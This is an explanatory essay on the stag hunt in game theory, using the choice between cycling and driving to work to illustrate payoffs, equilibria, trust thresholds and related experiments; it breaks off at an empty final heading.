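# The stag hunt as a model of socially responsible choices, such as cycling instead of driving

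## The stag hunt and the choice between cycling and driving

The stag hunt is a standard game in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate and by playing safe otherwise. Cooperating alone brings the worst result, so someone who is willing to cooperate may hold back without assurance that the others will too. For this reason, economists also call the stag hunt the assurance game.

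Cycling to work looks like a stag hunt. Where most people cycle, the air is cleaner and the roads are easier to ride on, but a lone cyclist among cars gets neither benefit. In *Engineering Resilience*, Malavalli, Sama and colleagues (2025) modelled the choice between cycling and driving as a stag hunt between two commuters. Their four-cell table is enough to show how people could keep driving even though they would all be better off if they all cycled.

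### A deer, a boat and a meadow

The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau told the original story in his *Discourse on Inequality*, while guessing at how early humans first came to work together. In his account, they joined forces when they needed to and parted when the need had passed. If they were hunting a deer, each man understood that he had to keep his post. But if a hare ran past one of them, he chased it and cared little that his companions lost the deer.

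Rousseau put this down to a lack of foresight, because people who gave no thought to tomorrow would not hold out for a deer. The hunters in his passage do not doubt one another. In the modern game, the hunter knows that the deer is the better meal but takes the hare because the others might leave their posts first.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms did much to make this version standard in *The Stag Hunt* (2001). Skyrms noticed that Rousseau had left much open, such as how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put. Skyrms settled such questions by assuming that each hunter goes for either deer or hare, that a hunter's chances of catching a hare do not depend on anyone else, and that nobody can bring down a deer alone. Skyrms sets the value of a hare at 3, a successful deer hunt at 4 for each of two hunters, and hunting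 deer alone at 0.

The stag hunt is also called the "assurance game", a name that follows a 1967 article by the economist Amartya Sen. The political scientist Robert Jervis used the game in 1978 to think about relations between states. Skyrms argued, in a presidential address to American philosophers, that it should be at the centre of thinking about the social contract, the arrangement by which people give up a lawless condition for common rules. He reasoned that life without the contract must be stable, or people would easily get out of it, and that life under the contract must be stable too, or it would not last. Working to bring the contract about is risky because others may not join in, whereas doing nothing carries no risk. Skyrms thought that reforming an existing arrangement has the same structure, with the status quo in the place of the hare. A town where people drive but might cycle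 instead would be a small example.

Skyrms also found stag hunts in David Hume, whose *Treatise of Human Nature* appeared about fifteen years before Rousseau's *Discourse*. Hume observed that two men pulling the oars of a boat row together without having promised each other anything, each assuming that the other will row. On Skyrms's reading, a man who rows while the other rests wastes his effort, like a hunter who waits for the deer alone.

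Whether two men rowing a boat are in a stag hunt depends on the circumstances, as Skyrms (2007) showed in *Evolution and the Social Contract* with three versions of the story. In the first, the men sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and there is a hot dinner on the far shore. Each would row even if the other did nothing, so cooperation is easy. In the second, they sit side by side with one oar each. A single rower only turns the boat in circles, so this is a stag hunt. In the third, they have a pair of oars each again, but there is no dinner and both are exhausted. Each would like to be across the lake but prefers not to row whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the better-known game in which each player gains by not cooperating although both would be better off if both cooperated. The setting is the same in all three versions, so it isn't enough to identify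 a stag hunt. Similarly, knowing that two commuters share a road isn't enough to tell whether their choice between cycling and driving is a stag hunt.

In Hume's other example, two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can easily know the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could never manage it. Skyrms took this to mean that a stag hunt gets harder as it gets larger, since every extra hunter is one more person to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives a different reading, in which the thousand fail because each hopes to enjoy a drained meadow without digging. Hume's text supports both readings, since he mentioned the difficulty of coordinating so complicated a plan and also that each person looks for a pretext to leave the burden to others. The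 difference matters for commuters because reassurance may be all that people need if they doubt each other, but it will do little for people who hope to leave the cycling to others.

### Payoffs and the commuter table

A game consists of players, the choices each can make, and a number, called a payoff, for each player under every combination of choices. A higher payoff means an outcome the player prefers. Here the players are two commuters, who can each cycle or drive. Each chooses without knowing what the other will do, so game theorists treat the choices as simultaneous, even if one commuter leaves home an hour earlier.

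Four letters stand for the payoffs in a game like this one, where both players face the same situation. A commuter gets R if both cycle, S for cycling while the other drives, T for driving while the other cycles, and P if both drive. The letters come from the prisoner's dilemma, where they stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. Malavalli and colleagues set R = 3, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 2. Each cell in the table below lists the first commuter's payoff, then the second's.

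| | Second commuter cycles | Second commuter drives |
|---|---|---|
| **First commuter cycles** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **First commuter drives** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both cycle, each gets 3, the best payoff in the table. Malavalli and colleagues justify this payoff by saying that widespread cycling improves the environment. If one cycles and the other drives, the cyclist puts up with traffic and fumes and gets 0, while the driver gets 2. The bottom left cell shows the same case with the commuters swapped. If both drive, each gets 2.

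A driver gets 2 whatever the other person does, so driving corresponds to hunting hare. This is a simplification, since one fewer car on the road ought to make driving slightly better, which would put T a little above P. Skyrms considered the same complication (a hare hunter might prefer the others to hunt deer, leaving more hares) and thought that such a small difference does not change the character of the game.

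A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the other commuter cycles, the best response is to cycle, for 3 instead of 2. If the other drives, the best response is to drive, for 2 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. Finding the equilibria is a matter of going through the cells and asking whether anyone would want to move:

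- **Both cycle.** A commuter who switches to driving falls from 3 to 2. Nobody gains by moving, so this is an equilibrium.
- **One cycles and the other drives.** The cyclist would rise from 0 to 2 by driving. The driver would also gain, from 2 to 3, by cycling. Neither mixed cell is an equilibrium.
- **Both drive.** A commuter who switches to cycling falls from 2 to 0. This is an equilibrium too.

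(If the commuters may also choose at random, there is a third equilibrium, at odds that leave each of them exactly indifferent between the bicycle and the car.)

Both commuters prefer the equilibrium in which they both cycle, but neither can reach it alone. Two drivers who know the payoffs in the table and agree that cycling would be better still have no reason to change unless each expects the other to change. Skyrms complained that game theory based on rational choice does little to explain how or why those expectations would change.

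### Two ways for an equilibrium to be better

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the commuter table, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is "both cycle", which gives each commuter 3, compared with 2 each if both drive.

In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. For a commuter who thinks this, cycling gives 1.5 on average, since it gives 3 if the other cycles and 0 if the other drives. Driving gives 2 for certain. "Both drive" is therefore risk-dominant, although "both cycle" is payoff-dominant because it gives each commuter 3 instead of 2.

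Having two equilibria need not make coordination difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* has an example in which two players get 10 each if both pick the first option, 1 each if both pick the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, but it is hard to imagine sensible players settling on the worse one. If each player thinks the other is equally likely to pick either option, the first has an expected payoff of 5 and the second only 0.5. Commuters face a harder choice because driving gives them a decent outcome whatever others do.

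Equilibria of the kind in the table depend only on the order in which a player ranks the outcomes. Risk dominance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, and so on the actual numbers. The 2007 lecture by Skyrms contains a stag hunt that differs from the commuter table in a single payoff, with S at 1 instead of 0. Setting it beside the commuters and the original hunters shows how much this can matter:

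| Game | R | S | T | P | Cooperating, at even odds | Playing safe, at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters, from Malavalli and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Deer and hare, from Skyrms in 2001 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Stag hunt from Skyrms in 2007 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three games have the same two equilibria. If a player thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action, the safe action has the higher expected payoff in the first two games, and the two actions have equal expected payoffs in the third. Making a lone cyclist's journey slightly less unpleasant is enough to remove driving's advantage for a commuter who thinks the other is as likely to cycle as to drive.

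Theorists have not agreed on which standard rational players should follow. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined both standards in 1988, favoured payoff dominance for the stag hunt, but Harsanyi later switched to the other standard. Skyrms held that rational players can reach the better equilibrium but need "a measure of trust" to do it. Trust in this sense is the probability that a person assigns to the others cooperating, and it does not require believing that they are kind or public-spirited. The trust threshold is the lowest probability at which cycling becomes the better choice, and it can be calculated from the four payoffs.

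### Why a driver may be neither selfish nor irrational

A person who drives because they expect others to drive may be neither selfish nor irrational. This is the main point the stag hunt adds to ordinary talk about responsible choices.

In the table, a commuter who expects the other to drive can expect a payoff of 0 from cycling and 2 from driving. Driving is therefore the rational choice, even if that expectation turns out to be mistaken.

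The payoffs in Malavalli and colleagues' model do not really support their description of driving as the selfish option. Someone who drives while the other person cycles lowers the cyclist's payoff by 3, but also lowers their own by 1, so they gain nothing by letting the other commuter down. More generally, payoffs are supposed to represent everything a player cares about, including other people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two saintly women each want only to feed the hungry children of a particular city, yet they can still end up in a prisoner's dilemma if the cities are different.

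Suppose the numbers in the table cover only each commuter's own comfort and health, and suppose both commuters care about the other as much as about themselves. Each would then judge an outcome by the sum of the two numbers in its cell, which is 6 if both cycle, 2 if only one does, and 4 if both drive. A commuter who expects the other to drive still does better to drive, by 4 to 2, because cycling alone would make the cyclist worse off without benefiting the driver. Two unselfish people can therefore both keep driving if each expects the other to. Concern for the other does help a commuter who is unsure, since cycling is now worth 4 and driving 3 if the other is equally likely to do either.

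Driving, by itself, is poor evidence of bad motives, because an observer cannot tell which drivers would still drive if everyone else cycled. Some would, so this does not show that actual drivers are blameless.

### What the table leaves out

Malavalli and colleagues built the table for a simulation of commuters and called it a simple set-up "with many inherent assumptions". Its payoffs are illustrative and do not come from asking or observing anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, advises that payoffs in any application should rest on sound empirical evidence.

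Some of the omissions would change the game. A person who lives thirty kilometres from work, or whose disability rules out a bicycle, may prefer driving even if everyone else cycles. For that person, R is below T, so cycling is not the better choice even if they trust others to cycle. Heavy rain could have the same effect on anyone for a day. The table also gives both commuters identical payoffs and gives a driver no benefit when the other commuter cycles, although one fewer car means slightly less traffic and slightly cleaner air.

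A real commuter also shares the road with thousands of others, most of them strangers. Some will cycle and others will drive, and the table doesn't show how many do each, which is what matters. In Hume's example, two neighbours can know each other's intentions about the meadow, but this isn't possible among a thousand people.

Anyone applying the table to a real town first has to find out whether its commuters rank the four outcomes in this order. Working out how much trust they need, or replacing the second commuter with a city, is worthwhile only after that.

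## Testing whether a choice is really a stag hunt

To find out whether a commuter is in a stag hunt, ask two questions. Would you cycle if everyone else did? Would you cycle if nobody else did? With only two commuters, "everyone else" just means the other one. Somebody who would cycle if the other cycled has R above T, and somebody who would drive if the other drove has P above S. The four possible pairs of answers give four different games:

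| Would you cycle if everyone else did? | Would you cycle if nobody else did? | Payoffs | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | R > T, P > S | Stag hunt |
| No | No | T > R, P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| No | Yes | T > R, S > P | Chicken |
| Yes | Yes | R > T, S > P | Harmony |

The commuter table, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 2, gives the stag hunt's answers.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each commuter would drive whatever the others do. Chicken is named after a contest in which two motorists drive straight at each other. Each hopes the other will swerve but would rather swerve than crash, so each does best by doing the opposite of the other. A commuter playing chicken would drive on a clear road but would rather cycle than sit in a jam. In a harmony game, cycling is the better choice whatever the others do, so there is no problem to solve.

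Cooperation fails for different reasons in these games. In *From Tragedy to Win-win*, Bruns (2018) identified the main difficulty as temptation in the prisoner's dilemma, mistrust in the stag hunt, and, in chicken, the risk of either disaster or an unequal result in which one player gives way. Suppose a town convinces its commuters that the others are about to start cycling. In a stag hunt, that could be enough to get them all to cycle. In a prisoner's dilemma it would change nothing, and in chicken it would lead them to drive.

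Neither of the two questions compares R with P, so a third is needed: would you rather everyone cycled or everyone drove? In the commuter table the answer is cycling, by 3 to 2. But some people like driving so much that they would rather everyone drove. They answer no to the first two questions, as people in a prisoner's dilemma do, but they would not be better off if everyone cycled. Bruns lists this case as Deadlock. A person might also do whatever most people do and still prefer that everyone drove.

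Each commuter has to answer separately, because two people on the same road can have different preferences. If one has stag hunt preferences and the other has prisoner's dilemma preferences, the second will drive whatever the first does. The first would prefer to cycle if the second did too, but will drive if they know the second won't cycle.

### When emptier roads favour the driver

When more people cycle, there are fewer cars on the road, so those who still drive get to work faster and park more easily. Driving may therefore be most attractive when everyone else cycles. If so, T (the payoff from driving while others cycle) could be higher than R (the payoff from cycling along with them), and the answer to "would you cycle if everyone else did?" would be no.

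The commuter table rules this out by assumption. Malavalli and colleagues cited environmental benefits as their reason for setting R at 3, but a driver breathes the same air as a cyclist, which makes the assumption harder to defend. If the other person's cycling is valuable because it makes the air cleaner, it should raise T as well as R, and the driver also gets the emptier road.

Suppose that a clear road and cleaner air together raise T from 2 to 3.5, and leave the other payoffs alone:

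| | Second commuter cycles | Second commuter drives |
|---|---|---|
| **First commuter cycles** | 3, 3 | 0, 3.5 |
| **First commuter drives** | 3.5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Driving now has a higher payoff than cycling whether the other commuter cycles (3.5 against 3) or drives (2 against 0). This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is "both drive", which gives each commuter 2, although each would get 3 if both cycled. Trust doesn't help, because even a commuter who is certain that the other will cycle does better by driving.

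A smaller rise in T would have left the game a stag hunt. Skyrms was right that a slight advantage for the hare hunter changes little, but in this table T must stay below 3. When the other commuter switches from driving to cycling, a driver's payoff rises from P to T, so the game remains a stag hunt only if that switch is worth less than 1 to the driver.

The best reply to the objection is that the same switch also raises a cyclist's payoff, from S to R. Fewer cars make cycling safer and more pleasant, and on shared roads they can make it quicker too. In a model described in The Knowledge Exchange, selfish choices make everyone's journey longer if driving is fairly cheap and congestion also holds up cyclists, pedestrians and bus passengers. In general, R exceeds T if the other person's switch helps a cyclist more than it helps a driver, by more than P − S. In the commuter table, the switch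 helps a cyclist by 3 and P − S is 2, so it must help a driver by less than 1.

The reply is weaker where cyclists already have good separate paths. Cyclists there gain little when someone else stops driving, because cars are not in their way. Riding alone is also less unpleasant, so S is higher. If S were 2.5 and T were 3.5, with R and P as before, the commuters would be playing chicken.

Writing in the NZ Herald about buses, the economist Ananish Chaudhuri denied that he would be better off driving if everyone else took the bus, and said he preferred to do whatever the others do. These preferences fit a stag hunt, but they are only one person's. How strongly emptier roads tempt other people to drive is an empirical question, and in a whole city the answer also depends on how congestion builds up as cars are added.

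### What drivers say they would do

Joshi, Joshi and Lamb (2005) surveyed 551 car owners in Oxford for *The Prisoners' Dilemma and City-Centre Traffic*. They described the four outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma as traffic situations, presented them in three pairs, and asked the owners which one in each pair they preferred. Only 2% gave the full set of preferences that defines a prisoner's dilemma. The most common set, given by 48%, fitted an assurance game.

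This is the best evidence that the stag hunt is a reasonable starting point for drivers, but the game doesn't fit slightly more than half of them. Four sets of preferences accounted for 93% of the answers, and Joshi and colleagues concluded that no single game represents the traffic problem. The 2% figure doesn't refute the empty-roads objection either, because a driver can prefer T to R without having the rest of the prisoner's dilemma preferences. Drivers can also tell a researcher that they would give up their cars if everyone else did, without having to follow through.

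*Car Versus Public Transportation?* (Van Vugt, Meertens and Van Lange, 1995) describes an earlier Dutch experiment in which researchers asked drivers to choose repeatedly between the car and the train, and varied what the drivers believed other people were doing. This choice raises the same questions as the one between the car and the bicycle. The researchers recruited 31 women and 25 men through advertisements in three local newspapers in Maastricht, and all of them drove to work every day.

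Van Vugt and colleagues first measured how much weight each person gave to other people's interests. Each subject chose 32 times between two ways of dividing imaginary money with a stranger. The researchers classified a subject only if at least 60% of these choices fitted a single pattern, and 50 of the 56 subjects met that standard. Twenty-two were prosocial, which meant they tended to maximise the joint total. Twenty-three mostly maximised their own share, and five tried to get ahead of the stranger. The researchers grouped these 28 as "proself", or self-interested.

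The subjects then imagined commuting 40 kilometres to work for a week. The train always took about 50 minutes, including the walk at each end. For half the subjects, the car always took 40 minutes. The others learned that it normally took 40 but could take up to 70 if many people drove. All of them read that cars would damage the roadside vegetation and add to the greenhouse effect, and that the train would do no harm.

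Each day, the subjects rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the car) to 7 (strongly for public transport) and chose between the two. They believed that 180 people at ten locations were doing the same on linked computers, but this group did not exist, and the daily reports of what the others had chosen were false. Half the subjects read that about 70% of commuters were driving, and the other half read that about 70% were taking public transport.

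Averaged from Tuesday to Friday, once the reports had begun, the ratings were:

| | Most others drive | Most others take public transport |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial subjects** | 4.77 | 5.75 |
| **Self-interested subjects** | 4.85 | 3.66 |

Prosocial subjects liked the train more when most others took it, whereas self-interested subjects liked it more when most others drove. Van Vugt and colleagues had predicted both patterns. They thought prosocial people see commuting as an environmental problem, which has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, while self-interested people see it as a matter of getting to work quickly, which has the structure of chicken.

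Chicken fits the self-interested subjects, at least where jams were possible. The train took 50 minutes, while the car took 61 or 62 if most people drove and 40 if most took the train. A person who cared only about time would therefore want to do the opposite of the majority. The average ratings fit this pattern. Relative to 4, the middle of the scale, they show a preference for the train when others drove and a slight preference for the car when others did not.

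The prisoner's dilemma is a less obvious fit for the prosocial subjects. Someone with prisoner's dilemma preferences does better to drive whatever the others do, so news about the others should not affect the choice. Van Vugt and colleagues relied on earlier experiments in which people cooperated more in prisoner's dilemmas when most others did, perhaps because what most people do sets a standard of proper behaviour. But if people want to meet that standard, and would rather take the train once others are taking it, their preferences have moved towards those of a stag hunt. The theory behind the experiment allows for this by distinguishing the "given" payoffs, which are a person's own immediate outcomes, from the "effective" payoffs, which also reflect wider concerns and guide what the person does. Prosocial commuters could have a prisoner's dilemma as their given game and a stag hunt as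 their effective one.

Even this reading goes a little beyond the data. On average, prosocial subjects leaned towards the train even when most others drove, with a rating of 4.77. Taken literally, that describes a harmony game, since they already preferred the train and preferred it more when others took it too. The average can also combine people who would take the train regardless with people who would take it only if others did.

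The experiment was small, with only 22 prosocial subjects spread over four conditions. Prosocial and self-interested subjects differed in how they responded to the majority, and this difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. But the rise among prosocial subjects and the fall among self-interested ones each reach that level only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

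The choices were also hypothetical. Everyone in the study drove to work, yet the prosocial subjects gave the train an average rating of 5.22. The researchers acknowledged that the subjects' wish to look good may have raised the ratings overall, but doubted that it could explain why the two groups responded to the majority in opposite ways.

A failed prediction casts more doubt on the chicken interpretation. If self-interested subjects preferred the train when others drove because they wanted to avoid jams, the pattern should have been stronger where jams were possible, but it was not. Where the car always took 40 minutes, it was 10 minutes faster than the train whatever anyone did, so travel times did not create a game of chicken. Van Vugt and colleagues suggested that their subjects doubted the promise of clear roads because they knew real traffic well. A quarter of the subjects who received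 that promise still expected delays, but the other three quarters apparently believed it.

So a modeller should not assume that all commuters are playing the same game. The Dutch experiment suggests that people can respond in opposite ways to the same news about others, and the Oxford survey found several common sets of preferences among car owners in one city. (Whether commuters who trust others more are readier to leave the car at home is a separate question, which the Dutch group took up in 1998.)

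### How a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt

Even if the empty-roads objection is correct and T is 3.5 for a single journey, the commuters may still be in a stag hunt if the model covers more than one journey or counts more than each person's own comfort.

Amartya Sen (1967) compared the two games in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, an article about how much a society should save for the future. He called them the isolation paradox and the assurance problem. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, explained that the isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma for many players. In the assurance problem, cooperating is the best response if and only if all the others cooperate.

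In both of Sen's games, the isolation paradox and the assurance problem, people would refuse to cooperate alone. The games differ only in whether a person would cooperate if everyone else did, and the empty-roads objection depends on the same question. The assurance problem's condition that everyone else cooperate is hard to meet in a large group, because one holdout is enough to make everyone else want to stop. With two players, the assurance problem is the ordinary stag hunt. Hammond argued that anyone who wants the best result for all should want to turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem.

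#### Repetition

People who expect to meet again can punish each other for failing to cooperate. Skyrms traced this argument to Hume and the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who warned that people who break agreements cannot expect others to keep accepting them as partners. Skyrms made the argument exact with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2. After each round there is a 0.6 chance of another, so the game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Each player either defects every time or follows a "trigger" strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting in every later round.

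Two trigger players get 3 a round, or 7.5 in all. Someone who always defects against a trigger player gets 4 once and then 2 a round for the 1.5 further rounds they can expect, for a total of 7. The trigger player in that match gets 1 and then the same 2 a round, for a total of 4. Two constant defectors get 5 each. Treating each strategy as a single choice gives a new game:

| | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
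| One round | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Repeated, with a 0.6 chance of another round | 7.5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

R is now above T and P is still above S, so the repeated game is a stag hunt. It remains a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of another round is below 0.5. Repetition does not guarantee cooperation, because the players still need to trust each other. When the chance of another round is 0.6, constant defection is also risk-dominant, and remains so until that chance reaches two thirds.

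With T at 3.5, the same calculation gives the commuters a stag hunt if the chance of another journey is above one third. People who commute every weekday easily meet that condition. But the argument also requires each commuter to notice when the other drives, and to go back to driving in response. Two colleagues who have agreed to cycle might do that. Strangers are unlikely to, and a driver who expects no reaction has no reason to give up the payoff of 3.5.

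#### A penalty for exploiting cooperators

A penalty can do the same within a single round. Bruns ranks each player's four outcomes from best to worst and shows how the games change when two neighbouring outcomes swap places. In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome is to defect while the other cooperates, and the second best is mutual cooperation. A penalty that reverses these two produces a stag hunt. For the commuters, the penalty for driving while the other cycles has to be more than 0.5, which brings T below 3.

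No real authority could fine only those drivers whose neighbours happen to be cycling. A parking or congestion charge falls on every driver, and so lowers P as well as T. Its effect depends on its size:

- A charge worth less than 0.5 to the driver leaves T above R, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.
- A charge between 0.5 and 2 produces a stag hunt. Cycling is then better in company but still worse alone.
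- A charge above 2 brings P below S and produces harmony, in which a commuter would cycle even if nobody else did.

A payment to cyclists would have the same thresholds, since it raises R and S instead. *Commuters' mode choice as a coordination problem* reports an experiment with 204 office workers in Hyderabad, in which bus subsidies and higher parking costs changed how people chose to travel. This makes charges a credible way to change a commuting game, but the numbers here are invented and can't be used to set the right charge for a particular town.

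#### Concern for others

People often cooperate in experimental prisoner's dilemmas, and CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* gives altruism as one possible explanation.

Suppose each commuter adds the other's payoff to their own, after multiplying it by a weight w. A weight of 0 means complete indifference to the other, and a weight of 1 means caring about both equally. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 3.5 and P = 2, the new payoffs are:

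- **Both cycle:** 3 + 3w
- **Cycling while the other drives:** 0 + 3.5w
- **Driving while the other cycles:** 3.5 + 0w
- **Both drive:** 2 + 2w

The new R exceeds the new T if 3 + 3w is greater than 3.5, which is true for any weight above 1/6. The new P exceeds the new S if 2 + 2w is greater than 3.5w, which is true for any weight below 4/3. Between those two values, the commuters are in a stag hunt. Some examples:

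| Weight on the other's payoff | R | S | T | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 3 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | Stag hunt |
| 3/2 | 7.5 | 5.25 | 3.5 | 5 | Harmony |

A commuter who cares about the other only a fifth as much as about themselves would cycle if the other did, because driving on the empty road would gain them just 0.5 and leave the cyclist 3 worse off. But even two commuters who care about each other as much as about themselves still face the stag hunt's problem of trust, as they did when T was 2.

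Concern for others does not always produce a stag hunt. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) derives general formulas for the two thresholds. It divides a player's concern between self and other into shares that add up to one, so the commuters' weights of 1/6 and 4/3 become shares of 1/7 and 4/7 for the other person. It calls a person between the two thresholds a conditional cooperator, who cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. In a prisoner's dilemma, conditional cooperators can exist only if the temptation to exploit a cooperator, T − R, is smaller than the loss from cooperating alone, P − S. For the commuters, the temptation is 0.5 and the loss is 2. In the prisoner's dilemma that Skyrms repeated, both are 1, so the two thresholds coincide at a weight of 1/2 and growing concern turns the game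 directly into harmony. If the temptation is larger than the loss, moderate concern produces chicken instead.

A modeller who calculates payoffs from travel times must also estimate how much commuters care about one another, or risk mistaking a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. Asking people whether they would cycle if everyone else did avoids the need for this estimate, because an honest answer already reflects their concern for others.

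## How much trust cooperation requires, and whether people choose accordingly

In a stag hunt between two commuters, each has to judge whether the other is likely enough to cycle to make cycling the better choice. The four payoffs determine the probability needed, which is called the trust threshold, p*.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability, in the first commuter's judgement, that the second will cycle. The probability that the second will drive is then 1 − p. The expected payoff of each choice is the average of its two possible payoffs, with these probabilities as the weights:

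- **Cycling:** pR + (1 − p)S
- **Driving:** pT + (1 − p)P

Cycling is at least as good as driving if

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P.

Putting the terms with p on the left and the terms with 1 − p on the right gives

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

Here R − T is what a commuter gains by cycling instead of driving if the other cycles, and P − S is what they lose by it if the other drives. Cycling is worthwhile if the gain times its probability is at least as large as the loss times its probability. Solving for p gives the threshold:

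p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

In the table from Malavalli and colleagues, P − S is 2 and R − T is 1, so p* is 2/3. If two commuters each think the other will probably cycle, but put the chance at only 60%, both should drive, because cycling has an expected payoff of 1.8 and driving has a payoff of 2. At 70%, both should cycle, because the expected payoff of cycling rises to 2.1.

The threshold p* depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. Doubling all four payoffs, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change it, so a modeller doesn't have to decide what a payoff of zero means. In the commuter table's third equilibrium, each person cycles with probability p*, which is 2/3.

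Driving is risk-dominant exactly when p*, the threshold for cycling, is above 1/2, which happens when P − S is larger than R − T. Skyrms's deer and hare game has a threshold of 3/4, and his 2007 game has one of exactly 1/2. The threshold is more informative than the label, because driving is risk-dominant both at 51%, where a little reassurance might persuade people to cycle, and at 99%, where almost nothing would.

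The calculation treats a certain payoff of 2 as equal to an even chance of 0 or 4. If the payoffs are amounts of money or minutes saved, someone who dislikes risk would need a probability above p* before cycling. Experimenters have tested whether this matters in practice.

### Unselfish commuters still need trust

For two commuters who care only about the total payoff, so that R, S, T and P become 6, 2, 2 and 4, the threshold is

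p* = (4 − 2) / ((4 − 2) + (6 − 2)) = 1/3.

Someone who thinks the other person is 60% likely to cycle should now cycle too, because the expected payoff is 4.4, compared with 2.8 for driving. If they think the likelihood is only 25%, they should still drive, for an expected payoff of 3.5 rather than 3.

For a commuter who gives the other commuter's payoff a weight of w, the threshold is 2 / (3 + 3w). It falls from 2/3 at a weight of 0 to 1/2 at a weight of 1/3, and to 1/3 at a weight of 1. The gain from joining a cyclist grows with w, because driving would leave that person alone in traffic and lower their payoff by 3. But the loss from cycling alone stays at 2, because a lone cyclist doesn't benefit the driver. The threshold stays above zero for anyone who gives their own payoff any weight.

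A commuter who learns that the other is unselfish has more reason to expect them to cycle, because an unselfish person needs less persuading. But the other may still drive, since they too will cycle only if they expect the first commuter to do so.

### When the good outcome needs everyone

Skyrms thought that a stag hunt gets harder with every extra hunter. Suppose a commuter gets 3 for cycling if ten other people all cycle, 0 if even one of them drives, and 2 for driving. For cycling to be at least as good as driving, the probability that all ten cycle must be at least 2/3. If each of them cycles independently with probability q, the probability that all ten do is q^10, so q must be at least the tenth root of 2/3, or about 0.96. With only one other person, q would need to be at least 2/3.

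| Number of others who must all cycle | Probability needed for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.96% |

Even when each of ten people is independently 90% likely to cycle, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. Hume's thousand neighbours would have needed to be almost certain that each of the others would do their part, even if none of them wanted to shirk.

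The two assumptions behind these numbers often make the problem look worse than it is. People's choices are rarely independent, since everyone on a street sees the same weather and hears the same news. In the extreme case where either everyone cycles or no one does, a 2/3 probability that they all cycle is enough, however many people there are. And on most roads, not everyone has to cycle, because one car among ten bicycles does limited harm.

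Some joint projects do depend on their least cooperative member, though, and economists have built laboratory games to model them. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of such experiments, describes the best known, from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Groups of 14 to 16 people played for ten rounds. In each round, everyone chose a whole number from 1 to 7. The higher the lowest number in the group, the more everyone earned, but each person lost 0.10 for every step their own number was above the lowest. Each person earned 1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 0.70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 when another person chose 1 earned only 0.10.

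If 7 and 1 were the only choices, choosing 7 would pay 1.30 if everyone else chose 7 and 0.10 otherwise, while choosing 1 would always pay 0.70. The threshold for choosing 7 would be a 1/2 chance that everyone else does. One other player would need to be only 50% likely to choose 7, but with 13 to 15 others, each would need to be about 95% likely to do so.

The groups quickly settled into the worst equilibrium, where everyone chooses 1. Several other experimenters got the same result with groups of 6 to 14. In some sessions, van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of choosing above the lowest number, which lowers the threshold to zero. The players soon reached the best outcome. When the cost was restored, they returned to the worst equilibrium, even though they had just seen one another choose high numbers.

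Pairs who stayed together did much better than pairs who changed partners every round, and only the fixed pairs could reach the best outcome. The threshold in a single round is 1/2 for both kinds of pair, so size can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a person with a fixed partner can choose a high number early on to show the partner what to expect. A commuter gets little from doing this among strangers.

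Large groups can also get stuck at an intermediate level of cooperation. In a second experiment, van Huyck and colleagues made the payoffs depend on the median choice of nine players instead of the lowest, so no single player could spoil the result. The players tended to stay near the median of the first round, whether it was good or bad. Devetag and Ortmann warn against comparing the two experiments directly, because the payoffs differed in other ways too.

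These early results persuaded many economists that coordination failure is common. Devetag and Ortmann disagreed, concluding that failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Later experimenters had seen coordination succeed more often when they raised the payoff of the best outcome or lowered the cost of effort. By the formula, both changes lower the threshold. Letting players talk first also helped, which is relevant to choosing an intervention. But these experiments fall well short of establishing that failure is the exception outside the laboratory.

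### Whether payoffs predict choices

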